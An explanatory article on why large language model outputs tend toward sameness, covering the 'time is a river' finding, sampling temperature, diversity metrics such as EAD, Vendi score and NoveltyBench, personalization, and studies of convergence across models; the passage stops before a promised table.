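# Why AI-generated content tends toward homogeneity, and whether personalization can counter it

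## What does it mean to say that AI-generated text is homogeneous?

Homogeneity is how much the texts in a set resemble one another; its opposite is diversity. It has become a concern with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because they often give many people nearly the same answer to a request that has many good ones.

In the best-known example, from *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each. The request didn't favour any particular image, yet the most common answer was that time is a river, and a smaller group of answers described time as a weaver. Several of the models came from China, and the American public broadcaster KQED reported that their answers were similar to those of American models.

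Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of what that study concluded, but not its finding that models often compare time to a river. They asked fifteen newer models for a metaphor about time and labelled what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, and a sculptor, the next most common comparison, appeared in 18.4 percent (some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares overlap). A river appeared in 90.2 percent of the 2,150 older answers that Jiang's team had shared with them.

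The case is vivid partly because time was one of the least diverse of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The river metaphor is also very old, going back at least to Heraclitus, so a group of people might often use it too. The University of Washington's Allen School (2026) was guessing when it suggested, in publicising the original study, that ten people might produce ten unique metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot but set them aside because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

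### How a language model produces a text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which can be a whole word or a piece of one.) The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the opening "So long and thanks for". In its simplified example, with a vocabulary of only four words, the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then draws one word at random according to those probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds "all" to the text and computes new probabilities for the word after "So long and thanks for all". It repeats this until it draws a marker that ends the text.

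The user's text is the prompt. Developers usually put a system prompt before it, a block of standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. Two people who type the same request into the same chatbot, with nothing else in the context, therefore start from identical probabilities, and their answers differ only by chance. When one image has most of the probability, their answers will often share it. Two answers picked at random from Schaeffer's 750 would both contain a river about 65 percent of the time.

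A setting called temperature controls how much luck gets in. The model first gives each candidate word a raw score *u*, and the program divides every score by the temperature τ before converting the scores into probabilities:

probability of word *i* = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ)

At τ = 1, the word "all" keeps its probability of 0.44. At τ = 0.5 its probability rises to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 to 0.95, so nearly every draw gives the same word. At τ = 10 it falls to 0.27, close to an even split among the four words. Changing τ affects how often the lower-ranked words are drawn, but not the ranking itself.

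The raw scores come from training, which developers carry out in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, they adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any document, but Anthropic's *Glossary* explains that it is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions.

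Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on instructions paired with suitable responses. They also collect human judgments about which of two responses is better and train the model to produce the kind people preferred, often through reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring responses more likely. Both pretraining and post-training affect how likely the model is to produce the river, so either could explain why it dominates.

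### Three kinds of sameness

People use "homogeneous" to describe several different situations. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) distinguishes them in its framework for variation in model outputs.

In the narrowest sense, AI-generated text is homogeneous when one model repeats itself, which Jiang and colleagues call intra-model repetition. For example, someone who asks for a joke on two different days might get a knock-knock joke both times. If this were the only problem, users could avoid it by switching to a different chatbot.

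Switching to another model doesn't add variety when different models give similar answers, which Jiang and colleagues call inter-model homogeneity. A person who asks five chatbots the same question may count the replies as five separate opinions, but the more alike the models are, the less each extra reply adds.

Homogeneity can also describe the work people produce with AI, meaning the final texts after they have accepted, rewritten or discarded its suggestions. Human editing can remove much of the sameness in the suggestions, but it can also leave the important similarities in place. If ten students take the same outline from a chatbot and write it up in their own words, their essays will share few sentences but make the same argument. So evidence that models repeat themselves doesn't establish that their users' work has converged, which has to be measured in the work itself.

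Homogeneity is a property of a set of texts, so a reader who sees one text at a time can't detect it. Suppose a hundred people ask for a short story and each receives a version of the same tale about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter in a bottle. If each person shows it to a different friend, every friend may reasonably find it inventive, because they are all reading the story for the first time. The hundred stories are nearly uniform as a set, but creativity ratings of single texts can't reveal that. A set can also be very diverse and contain nothing worth reading, as a hundred strings of random words would.

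### When sameness is a loss

Uniform answers are appropriate for many requests. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight categories by what would count as a meaningful difference between two answers. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer, so no difference would be meaningful. Answers to "How many divisors does 196 have?" should always arrive at nine, although the explanations can use different methods. But a user who asks twice for a riddle or a Mother's Day gift suggestion would generally want something new the second time.

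A single reply can need both uniformity and variety. In Dhingra's example, a person asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The reply should give everyone the same warnings about dangerous doses but suggest a wide range of treatments.

Sameness makes story ideas less useful, since a tenth story about a lighthouse keeper adds little to the first nine. It can do more damage when people ask for strategies. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) describes independent investment teams that all take advice from language models. Each recommendation may be sensible, but if every team receives the same one, they hold the same positions and lose money on the same day, so the risk compounds across teams that looked independent. On contested questions, such as those about politics or values, a single default answer crowds out the other positions that reasonable people hold, and it does so across the chatbot's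 whole audience.

### Personalization, and the proposal to test

If AI-generated text is homogeneous because everyone starts from the same probabilities, one natural remedy is personalization, which means conditioning a model on information about a real individual user. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists user profiles, past conversations and inferred preferences among the kinds of information developers use.

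Information about a user can reach the model in several ways. The simplest is through the prompt: the user fills in a questionnaire, and the software puts a summary of the answers before every request. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) calls this survey-based personalization and distinguishes it from memory-based personalization, which draws on the user's earlier conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes how ChatGPT stores a memory either because the user asks it to or because the system identifies a detail that might be useful later. Developers can also fine-tune the model's weights on one person's data, which changes the output probabilities without adding anything to the prompt.

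A persona prompt, by contrast, describes an invented or borrowed character ("you are a retired sea captain") who may have nothing to do with the user. The literature uses the term inconsistently. *Breaking Homogeneity*, for example, defines a persona as the traits of the human user.

In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, which reports an experiment on marketing campaigns, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) give the clearest version of the proposal that personalization could counter homogeneity. They suggest that personalization introduces "individual-specific priors that shift the generative model away from average predictions". In statistics, a prior is what one takes to be likely before looking at the evidence. An individual-specific prior is information about one person that changes which outputs the model treats as likely before it is given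 the task. For example, if a profile mentions that the user keeps bees, images of hives and honeycomb may become more likely before anyone has asked about time. The "average" is the typical answer, the one the model is most likely to give when it has no information about who is asking.

Kelley and colleagues also expect this shift to open up a wider range of solutions, but that doesn't follow from the claim about moving away from the average. They acknowledge that personalization may make homogenization worse in some circumstances.

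### Two people, ten requests each

In an invented example, Ana, a beekeeper, and Ben, a night nurse, each ask a chatbot ten times for a metaphor about time. Without user profiles, the model gives each of them eight rivers, one thief and one weaver. With profiles, it gives Ana a beehive all ten times and Ben a dripping infusion bag all ten times. One can count how many pairs of answers match.

| | Matching pairs, one answer from Ana and one from Ben | Matching pairs among Ana's own ten answers |
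|---|---|---|
| Without profiles | 66 of 100 | 28 of 45 |
| With profiles | 0 of 100 | 45 of 45 |

Between-user diversity, which is how much outputs differ from one person to another, has gone from low to complete. Within-user variety, which is how much one person's outputs differ over repeated requests, has disappeared. For each person, the model has replaced its average answer with a new one that it repeats every time. The change across all twenty answers is mixed, because the most common metaphor's share has dropped from 80 percent to 50, but the number of different metaphors has fallen from three to two.

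The distinction is older than chatbots. It comes up in work on recommender systems, the software that picks films or songs for people. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, give each item a number for its genre, so that each user *j* has a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² over the items that they consume. Inter-user diversity is then the variance of the means across users, Var(μⱼ), and intra-user diversity is the average of the individual variances, E(σⱼ²). If every user consumes the same number of items, the variance of the whole pool is exactly the sum of the two:

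total variance = Var(μⱼ) + E(σⱼ²)

The total can therefore rise even if either part falls. In a filter bubble, people with different tastes see less and less in common. Anwar and colleagues define the strength of a filter bubble as the first part divided by the second. By this definition, Ana and Ben are in a very strong filter bubble when their profiles are switched on.

Output can also be varied for each user but the same across users. For example, a chatbot could offer everyone the same list of ten excellent and quite different metaphors. The survey *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023) notes more generally that high diversity for individuals doesn't imply high diversity across the system, or vice versa.

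Low within-user variety can be appropriate. Dhingra argues that conversational replies should differ across users but stay consistent with each user's preferences, and someone who has asked for plain prose presumably wants it every time. Consistency in style or tone becomes a problem when it extends to the options offered and useful ones are left out, which Wang and colleagues call preference narrowing. An editor reading submissions from two hundred writers will care mostly about between-user diversity, while a novelist asking for a fifth way out of a plot problem needs within-user diversity.

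## How are homogeneity and creativity measured?

Ana's and Ben's metaphors were easy to compare because each answer was a single image, so a pair either matched or didn't. Whole stories and essays rarely match exactly. To measure their homogeneity, a researcher has to decide whether to compare their words, their meaning, or what a reader could do with them, and then combine many comparisons into one number. Different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same texts.

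### Counting words

The simplest measures count repeated wording. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and the distinct score of a set of texts is the number of different n-grams in it divided by the total number. For example, "Time is a river that carries us all" and "Like a river, time sweeps everyone along" contain thirteen two-word runs between them. Only "a river" occurs twice, so twelve are different and the score is 0.92. "Time is a thief that robs us all" and "Time is a healer that mends us all" contain fourteen, eleven of them different, for a score of 0.79. The first pair therefore scores as more diverse, even though it repeats one metaphor and the second pair uses two with opposite meanings.

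Long texts also score lower than short ones, because words inevitably recur. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, found that the distinct score tended to fall in a straight line as replies in several collections of conversations got longer. Their expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) corrects for this:

EAD = *U* / (*V* × [1 − ((*V* − 1)/*V*)^*T*])

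Here *U* is the number of different n-grams, *T* the total number and *V* the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the expected number of different words after drawing *T* words at random from *V* equally likely ones. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, that is about 95 for 100 draws and 632 for 1,000. A 100-word text with 48 different words and a 1,000-word text with 316 score 0.48 and 0.32 on the distinct metric, but both have an EAD of 0.50. The scale is somewhat artificial because real writers don't draw words with equal probability. A short text with no repeated words can also score slightly above 1.

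Both scores pool all the texts, so a text that keeps repeating itself lowers them even if it has nothing in common with the others. BLEU, originally a score for machine translations, avoids this by comparing texts in pairs. It measures how many of the word sequences in one text, usually up to four words long, also occur in the other. A high average over all pairs means the set is homogeneous. BLEU detects stock phrases and copied sentences well but, like the distinct score, misses paraphrase.

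### Comparing meanings

To get at meaning, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers (a vector) such that texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance, and averaging that over all pairs of *n* texts gives the most common measure of diversity in meaning:

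mean pairwise distance = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ)), summed over all pairs *i* < *j*

where *e*ᵢ is the vector for text *i*. The two river sentences should be close together by this measure, although they share few words.

Diversity of wording can rise while diversity of meaning falls. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had several versions of an open model, Olmo 3, write sixteen answers to each prompt. On story prompts, the EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished version that reasons before it answers, while the mean pairwise distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model used a wider range of words to write stories that were more alike, so a study that only counted n-grams would have reported a large gain in diversity.

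Embedding distance misses much of what people judge similar, as Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Averaging it over pairs also combines three properties that Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) separate in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*: variety, balance and disparity. For metaphors about time, variety would be the number of different images, balance how evenly the answers are spread over them, and disparity how different the images are from one another.

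Su and colleagues built sequences of five datasets in which only one of these properties increased, and checked whether each of 21 embedding measures put the datasets in the right order. Mean pairwise distance did well on artificial data, but on sentences from Wikipedia its correlation with the correct order fell to roughly half. It also tracked balance poorly with one embedding model and well with another. They advise against using it at all. However, their datasets had 10,000 items each and the texts were single sentences, whereas studies of homogeneity often compare a few dozen long answers. Their result is a good reason not to rely on mean pairwise distance alone, but it doesn't overturn every finding based on it.

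Embeddings can also put opposite opinions close together, because "Remote work makes people productive" and "Remote work makes people unproductive" share a topic. A contradiction score addresses this with an inference classifier, a model trained to classify whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment and average the result over both orders of the pair. They then subtract the mean over all pairs from 1. A score near 0 means that the answers imply one another, a score near 1 means that they are logically unrelated, and a score above 1 means that they contradict one another more than they agree.

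Measuring contradiction between answers is most useful for opinions and advice. Two short stories can contradict each other just by giving the lighthouse keeper different ages, which isn't a very interesting kind of diversity. The classifier also learned from single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compare the first sentence of one answer with the first of the other, the second with the second, and so on. Putting the same points in a different order could distort the comparison. A high score can also be hard to interpret. On prompts about contested values, the answers from the reasoning version of Olmo 3 were 78 percent closer together in embedding distance than the base model's, yet they still contradicted one another on balance. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't determine whether the model was expressing a real range of positions or was just incoherent.

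### The effective number of different outputs

A mean pairwise distance of 0.4 is hard to picture. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed a more intuitive scale from ecology, where the diversity of a forest can be expressed as the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. Their score starts from a table *K* of the similarities between every pair of *n* texts, with 1 for a text's similarity to itself. Dividing the table by *n* and computing its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ gives *n* numbers that are never negative and add up to 1, so they can play the part of the species' shares in the forest. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

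Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score ranges from 1, when the texts are all identical (one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0), to *n*, when they have nothing in common (every eigenvalue is 1/*n*).

Suppose two outputs have a similarity of 0.8. The rows of the table are then (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and dividing the table by 2 gives eigenvalues of (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 and (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1. The entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.325, and exp(0.325) ≈ 1.38, so the two outputs count as about 1.38 different ones.

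The average distance flattens out as a set becomes more diverse, but the Vendi score doesn't. The table below shows this for ten answers, assuming answers in the same group are identical and answers in different groups have nothing in common.

| Ten answers | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1 |
| Two groups of five | 0.56 | 2 |
| Five groups of two | 0.89 | 5 |
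| All different | 1 | 10 |

The Vendi score also reflects whether features vary independently. Suppose two stories have a similarity of 1 if they share both genre and setting, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. One set contains two ghost stories at sea and two love stories in a city. Another contains one story for each combination of these genres and settings. The average similarity between two stories is one third in both sets, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and 2.83 for the second, where genre and setting vary independently.

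The Vendi score is only as good as the similarities used to compute it. Karouzos and colleagues compute theirs from the same embeddings as their mean pairwise distance, so they note that agreement between the two is expected and isn't independent confirmation. The "effective number" shouldn't be taken too literally, because answers to the same prompt share a topic and the similarity between their embeddings is rarely zero. If every pair among ten answers had a similarity of 0.5, the Vendi score would be 5.3, even if a reader saw ten different ideas.

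A score for a whole pool of texts can also hide a loss of variety within each user's texts. If identical metaphors have a similarity of 1 and different ones 0, Ana's and Ben's combined twenty answers have a Vendi score of 1.89 without profiles and 2 with them, so variety seems almost unchanged. But the score for each person's ten answers drops from 1.89 to 1.

### Scoring creativity

People usually judge creativity one piece at a time. Psychologists commonly define a creative product as both novel and useful. In a typical study, several people rate each text on both qualities without knowing who wrote it, and the researchers average their ratings. The final score depends on how the researchers then combine novelty and usefulness. On a seven-point scale, a practical but completely familiar idea (novelty 1, usefulness 7) averages 4, the same as an idea rated 4 on both. If the researchers multiply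 the ratings instead, the familiar idea gets 7 and the other gets 16.

Standard tests make it easier to compare studies. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list as many uses as they can for an everyday object such as a tin can. Researchers can count the uses (fluency), count the categories they fall into (flexibility) and score how unusual they are (originality). One traditional method gives a use a higher originality score if few other participants thought of it, so the score depends partly on the group. If many participants list "drum" because a chatbot suggested it to everyone, that use will score low.

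In the Divergent Association Task, people name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. The score is again the mean pairwise embedding distance, here calculated between the words in one person's list (usually the first seven valid ones) and multiplied by 100. A program that drew nouns at random from a dictionary would probably score well. If a chatbot gave every user the same list of very different words, they would probably all score well too, even though their answers were identical.

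Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, one model answers creativity tests, such as listing uses for a tin can, and a model from another company judges the answers. Researchers can then score thousands of answers, but the judge may give higher scores to the kinds of ideas that models tend to write. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) did part of their study on computer programs so that they could run the outputs instead of having one model judge another. They were particularly wary of using weaker models to evaluate stronger ones.

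### Distance from the average

A quicker method is to embed a text and measure its distance from the average embedding. Typical answers lie near the average, so a text far from it should be atypical, though not necessarily creative.

If the average comes from the set itself, measuring distance from it is almost the same as measuring pairwise distance. For vectors of length 1, the mean squared distance from the set's average equals the mean pairwise cosine distance multiplied by (*n* − 1)/*n*, so near-copies always lie close to their own average. But if researchers want to know how far personalized answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones, they use the average of the usual answers instead. The personalized answers can then all be far from that average and still be nearly identical to each other.

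Suppose a chatbot usually answers with a metaphor about rivers. A new version gives three users a metaphor about a parking meter, in slightly different words, and the vectors for these answers lie at 80, 82 and 84 degrees from the average of the usual answers, in the same plane and on the same side of it. Their cosine distances from that average are very large (0.83, 0.86 and 0.90), but their mean distance from one another is only about 0.001. Measuring distance from the old average would therefore show a great improvement, even though the new version has only replaced one cliché with another.

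Distance from the average also doesn't measure usefulness. An answer to the wrong question could be further from the average than any good answer. A text's embedding can also shift without the text containing a new idea. If Ana asks for a campaign to promote a café and the chatbot has been told that she keeps bees, it might propose the same loyalty card it proposes to everyone, but with a honeycomb design and a slogan about busy bees. The new words and topics would probably shift the embedding, even though the strategy is the same.

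### Holding quality fixed

Raising a model's temperature far enough makes its outputs more diverse but also worse, because they become closer to random words. A comparison of diversity therefore means little unless the outputs are about equally good or the measure accounts for quality.

Shypula and colleagues propose to count only the diversity among outputs that meet a standard of quality, which they call effective semantic diversity. In its simplest form, it is the number of different valid outputs divided by the number of all outputs. They had models write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two programs were the same if they returned the same results. For stories, where no such test exists, a language model scored the quality *Q* of each story and the similarity of each pair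 from 0 to 1, and the distance between two stories was

*d* = *Q*₁ × *Q*₂ × (1 − similarity)

so a pair adds little if either story is poor.

Shypula and colleagues found that including quality in the measure reversed the ranking of the models. Base models were more diverse than post-trained ones by 3.6 standard deviations when only the dissimilarity of the stories counted, but post-trained models scored higher by 1.5 standard deviations when quality was included.

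The reversal can occur even if post-training makes good outputs less varied. Suppose one model writes ten programs, of which four work and all four are different, while another writes ten that all work but include only five different ones. The first scores 0.4 and the second 0.5, although half of the second model's working programs are duplicates. Shypula and colleagues found that, among valid programs, models trained on human preferences produced more duplicates than models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. The preference-trained models still scored higher overall because more of their programs worked. A user who wants one more usable option may care about the combined score, but finding out whether good answers are becoming more alike requires comparing only the valid outputs.

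Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) take the user's point of view more directly in *NoveltyBench*. They treat two answers as functionally equivalent unless someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot but new character names doesn't count as new. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. To score a model, they go through its answers one by one, use the classifier to compare each with a randomly chosen member of every existing group, and start a new group if none matches. The number of groups among *k* answers is the score distinctₖ. The score is easy to interpret, but the classifier makes many mistakes. The paper reports its accuracy on the remaining 100 pairs as 79 percent in one place and 71 percent in another.

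Their benchmark contains 1,100 prompts with many acceptable answers, most of them taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers to each prompt from twenty models that were current in early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76 different answers on average and GPT-4o gave 2.88. The small Llama 3.2-1B gave 6.74, but many of them weren't very good, as a second score makes clear:

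utilityₖ = [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*^*k*)] × Σᵢ *p*^(*i* − 1) × *u*ᵢ × newᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the quality of answer *i* on a scale from 1 to 10, estimated by another model, and newᵢ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. *p* is the chance that a user asks for another answer after seeing one. Zhang and colleagues set it at 0.8, so later answers count for less. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would get 2.24 out of 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 2.36, and Llama 3.2-1B, despite its variety, got only 2.81. The best score was 4.63, for another small model, Gemma 2-2B, which gave 5.66 different answers.

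For a human comparison, eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts themselves. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o answers that the paper prints recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. But each person answered only once, and Zhang and colleagues note that any one of them would probably name the same car every time. The human figure therefore measures between-user diversity. It is a fair standard for what a chatbot gives to a population, but it isn't evidence that one person would give more varied answers than the model if asked repeatedly.

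Jain and colleagues consider even a definition based on usefulness too general, so they gave language-model judges a separate criterion for each task category, such as different plot elements for stories and different viewpoints for advice. They tested the judges against eleven people, who labelled 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as meaningfully different or not without seeing the criteria. The judges' verdicts correlated with the majority's at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance, 0.63 for vocabulary and 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier.

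The judges' advantage over embedding distance was largest for questions with one correct answer, where the judges agreed perfectly with the majority and embedding distance had a correlation of only 0.43. This is probably because two replies can surround the same fact with different details. The judges had no clear advantage for creative writing, where the three ranged from 0.67 to 0.87 and embedding distance reached 0.79. These differences are rough, with only fifteen pairs in each category, but they suggest that embeddings are a more reasonable choice for stories than for factual questions.

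The choice of measure also affects how much quality seems to fall as diversity rises. When Jain and colleagues measured GPT-4o's diversity by vocabulary and its quality with a general-purpose scoring model, more diverse answers scored considerably worse. When they measured both with criteria suited to each task, the loss of quality was negligible. On questions with a single correct answer, high temperatures and general requests for diversity led models to give two different answers on average. A general diversity score would count that as an improvement, although at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

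## How alike are the answers of different models?

The time metaphors came from a much larger study. Jiang and colleagues wanted to test models on requests that people really make, so they took 37,426 short English requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They had GPT-4o sort the requests by whether they had one good answer or several. The 26,070 open-ended requests make up a dataset called Infinity-Chat. GPT-4o labelled 58 percent of them as requests for creative content, such as a joke about electric vehicles, and 15.2 percent as brainstorming.

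Jiang and colleagues used 100 of these requests in their experiments and asked three people to judge each one. The majority considered 89 of them open-ended, but people disagreed about how open-ended they were. About 35 percent of the judgments put the number of reasonable answers above twenty, and 19 percent put it below three, so some similarity between answers is unavoidable.

### Repetition within and across models

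More than 70 models answered each request fifty times. The temperature was 1 and top-p was 0.9, so each word was drawn only from the most likely words that together held 90 percent of the probability. Jiang and colleagues then averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of answers a model gave to the same request. Among the 25 models in their main analysis, this average exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases.

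The figure for the full list, which includes many small models, was about 70 percent. The similarity of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers exceeded 0.8 on 83 of the 100 requests, while that of Llama 3.2-1B's answers did so on only 39. Llama's lower count is consistent with its results in NoveltyBench, where it gave many different but often poor answers. Rewording a request made little difference. In a test with 42 models, answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.82, and answers to paraphrases of it had an average of 0.78.

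Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. For example, GPT-4o's answers had a similarity of 0.81 to those of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and 0.75 to those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.88 to one another. Some answers also shared exact phrases. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two models gave identical mottos for a self-help page, but both were Qwen models from the same company.

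Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each request, picked the fifty most similar to one another, and counted how many models had written them. On average the fifty came from about eight models, whereas all of them could have come from one if every model had its own distinctive answers. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that fifty answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models, so the models were far from interchangeable.

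### What a similarity of 0.8 means

To give their scores a scale, Jiang and colleagues compared random pairs of answers from the whole collection, which had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. They note that this isn't a matched baseline, since most of these pairs don't share a topic.

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for a fairer baseline in the answers of 43 of the same models. They compared pairs of answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. When they separated the ideas by clustering the embeddings, the median similarity was 0.72, and 32 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. When they instead had a language model label the main idea of each answer, the median was 0.70, and 20 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

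Even when Jiang and colleagues used min-p, a word-sampling method designed to increase variety, 61.2 percent of pairs of the models' answers still exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than the original comparison suggested. Their baseline also consists of models' answers, so a common chatbot style may have raised it. Measuring that effect would require human answers to the same requests.

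They also dispute the original description of the time metaphors as two clusters, rivers and weaving. Weaving appeared in only 3.3 percent of the older answers, fewer than the 4.5 percent that mentioned a thief. The pattern is closer to one dominant metaphor with a long tail of rare ones. In Schaeffer's newer answers, much of the tail came from five models that often offered several metaphors to choose from. The effective number of metaphors was 6.23 across all the answers but only 1.86 among the 617 that used just one. Of those 617, 85.1 percent used the river.

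### Scoring equally good answers

Jiang and colleagues also examined the programs that score answers. If such a program scores one of several equally good answers higher than the others, a model trained on those scores may learn to give that answer to everyone.

For 50 of the requests, they collected 25 human ratings of each of 15 answers and 25 judgments of each of 10 pairs of answers, 31,250 in total. They compared these with scores from 56 ordinary language models, six reward models (which developers train to predict human preferences), and four language models prompted to act as judges. The ordinary models' scores reflected the probability they assigned to an answer.

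Jiang and colleagues found that all three kinds of program agreed less with the average human rating among answers of similar quality, and among answers that people disagreed about. Some of this drop is expected, because when answers have nearly equal average ratings, more of the difference between them is due to chance, which no program can predict. The results are a reason to worry about reward models, but they don't establish how strongly these models favour particular answers.

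### Comparing models with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025) compare models with people in *We're Different, We're the Same*, although on standard creativity tests instead of everyday requests. They tested 102 people and 22 models, and limited the main comparison to seven models from seven developers. They used the Alternative Uses Task, the Divergent Association Task, and Forward Flow, in which a person starts from a word such as "candle" and keeps writing down the next word that comes to mind, up to twenty words.

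They scored the originality of each participant's answers. Then they embedded each list of answers as one text and measured the average distance between different participants' lists.

| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
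| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were about as original as the people, but the models' answers were much more alike. Chatbot use among the human participants could have distorted the comparison, so Wenger and Kenett checked it against answers that other researchers had collected in person, before chatbots became common. People's answers differed from one another by broadly similar amounts in both sets.

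Part of the gap on the Alternative Uses Task seems to come from phrasing. When Wenger and Kenett kept only the one-word uses, the average distance was 0.708 between models and 0.850 between people, about half the original gap. Instructions also affected the distance between models, which rose from 0.459 to 0.576 with a system prompt that asked for bold, original answers and promised $200 for the highest score. Even a prompt that asked for answers as generic as possible raised it, to 0.492. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts designed to get models away from obvious ideas. Some made individual ideas more novel, but the models' solutions remained similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

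Wenger and Kenett also compared five of Meta's Llama models with the models from different developers. The average distance was 0.441 within the Llama family and 0.445 across developers. Choosing models from different companies had no clear benefit, though with so few models they could easily have missed a modest difference. *PNAS Nexus* published a version of the study as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026).

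### Three years of new models

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for a trend in the similarity of 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. They had each model list uses for ten objects and answer the 100 Infinity-Chat requests, once each. They sorted the models into nine groups by release date and, within each group, measured the embedding distance between answers from different providers' models.

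On the Alternative Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On the Infinity-Chat requests, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Because some providers release many more models than others, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time with one randomly chosen model per provider in each group. The distance declined in every repetition on both sets of requests.

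The direction of the trend is therefore fairly certain, but the decline on real requests is small. The larger decline on the Alternative Uses Task may partly reflect the length of the answers, because Patel and colleagues embedded each list of uses as a single text and didn't control for its length. When Wenger and Kenett worded the same task in a way that led models to write longer uses, the distance between models was 0.427 instead of 0.459. If newer models write longer lists, the added length could explain some of the apparent convergence.

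### Meaning, wording and layout

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the convergence also appears on measures other than embedding similarity. They used 25 measures, covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style, and first compared them with human judgment. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers to Infinity-Chat requests, three to a pair. The raters judged overall similarity first and, a day later, similarity of meaning and of form separately.

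Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning. Its correlation with the ratings of form was 0.140, too low to distinguish from zero. A sentence-matching measure did better on meaning, with a correlation of 0.606. It matches each sentence in either answer to the most similar sentence in the other, averages the similarities in each direction, and combines the two averages. Two answers that make different points about the same topic can have similar overall embeddings, but fewer of their sentences will match. Even a perfect measure would have had a correlation well below 1, because the raters didn't agree closely: two people's ratings of meaning had an average correlation of 0.445.

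Qiu and colleagues then collected at least thirty usable answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 requests. For every measure, they calculated the average distance *D* between two answers to the same request from the same model, between two answers to the same request from different models, and between two answers picked at random from the whole collection. They combined these in a normalized similarity score:

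*N* = (*D*(random) − *D*(different models)) / (*D*(random) − *D*(same model))

*N* is 1 if answers from different models are no further apart than answers from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. The table shows results for six of the measures, with distances rounded.

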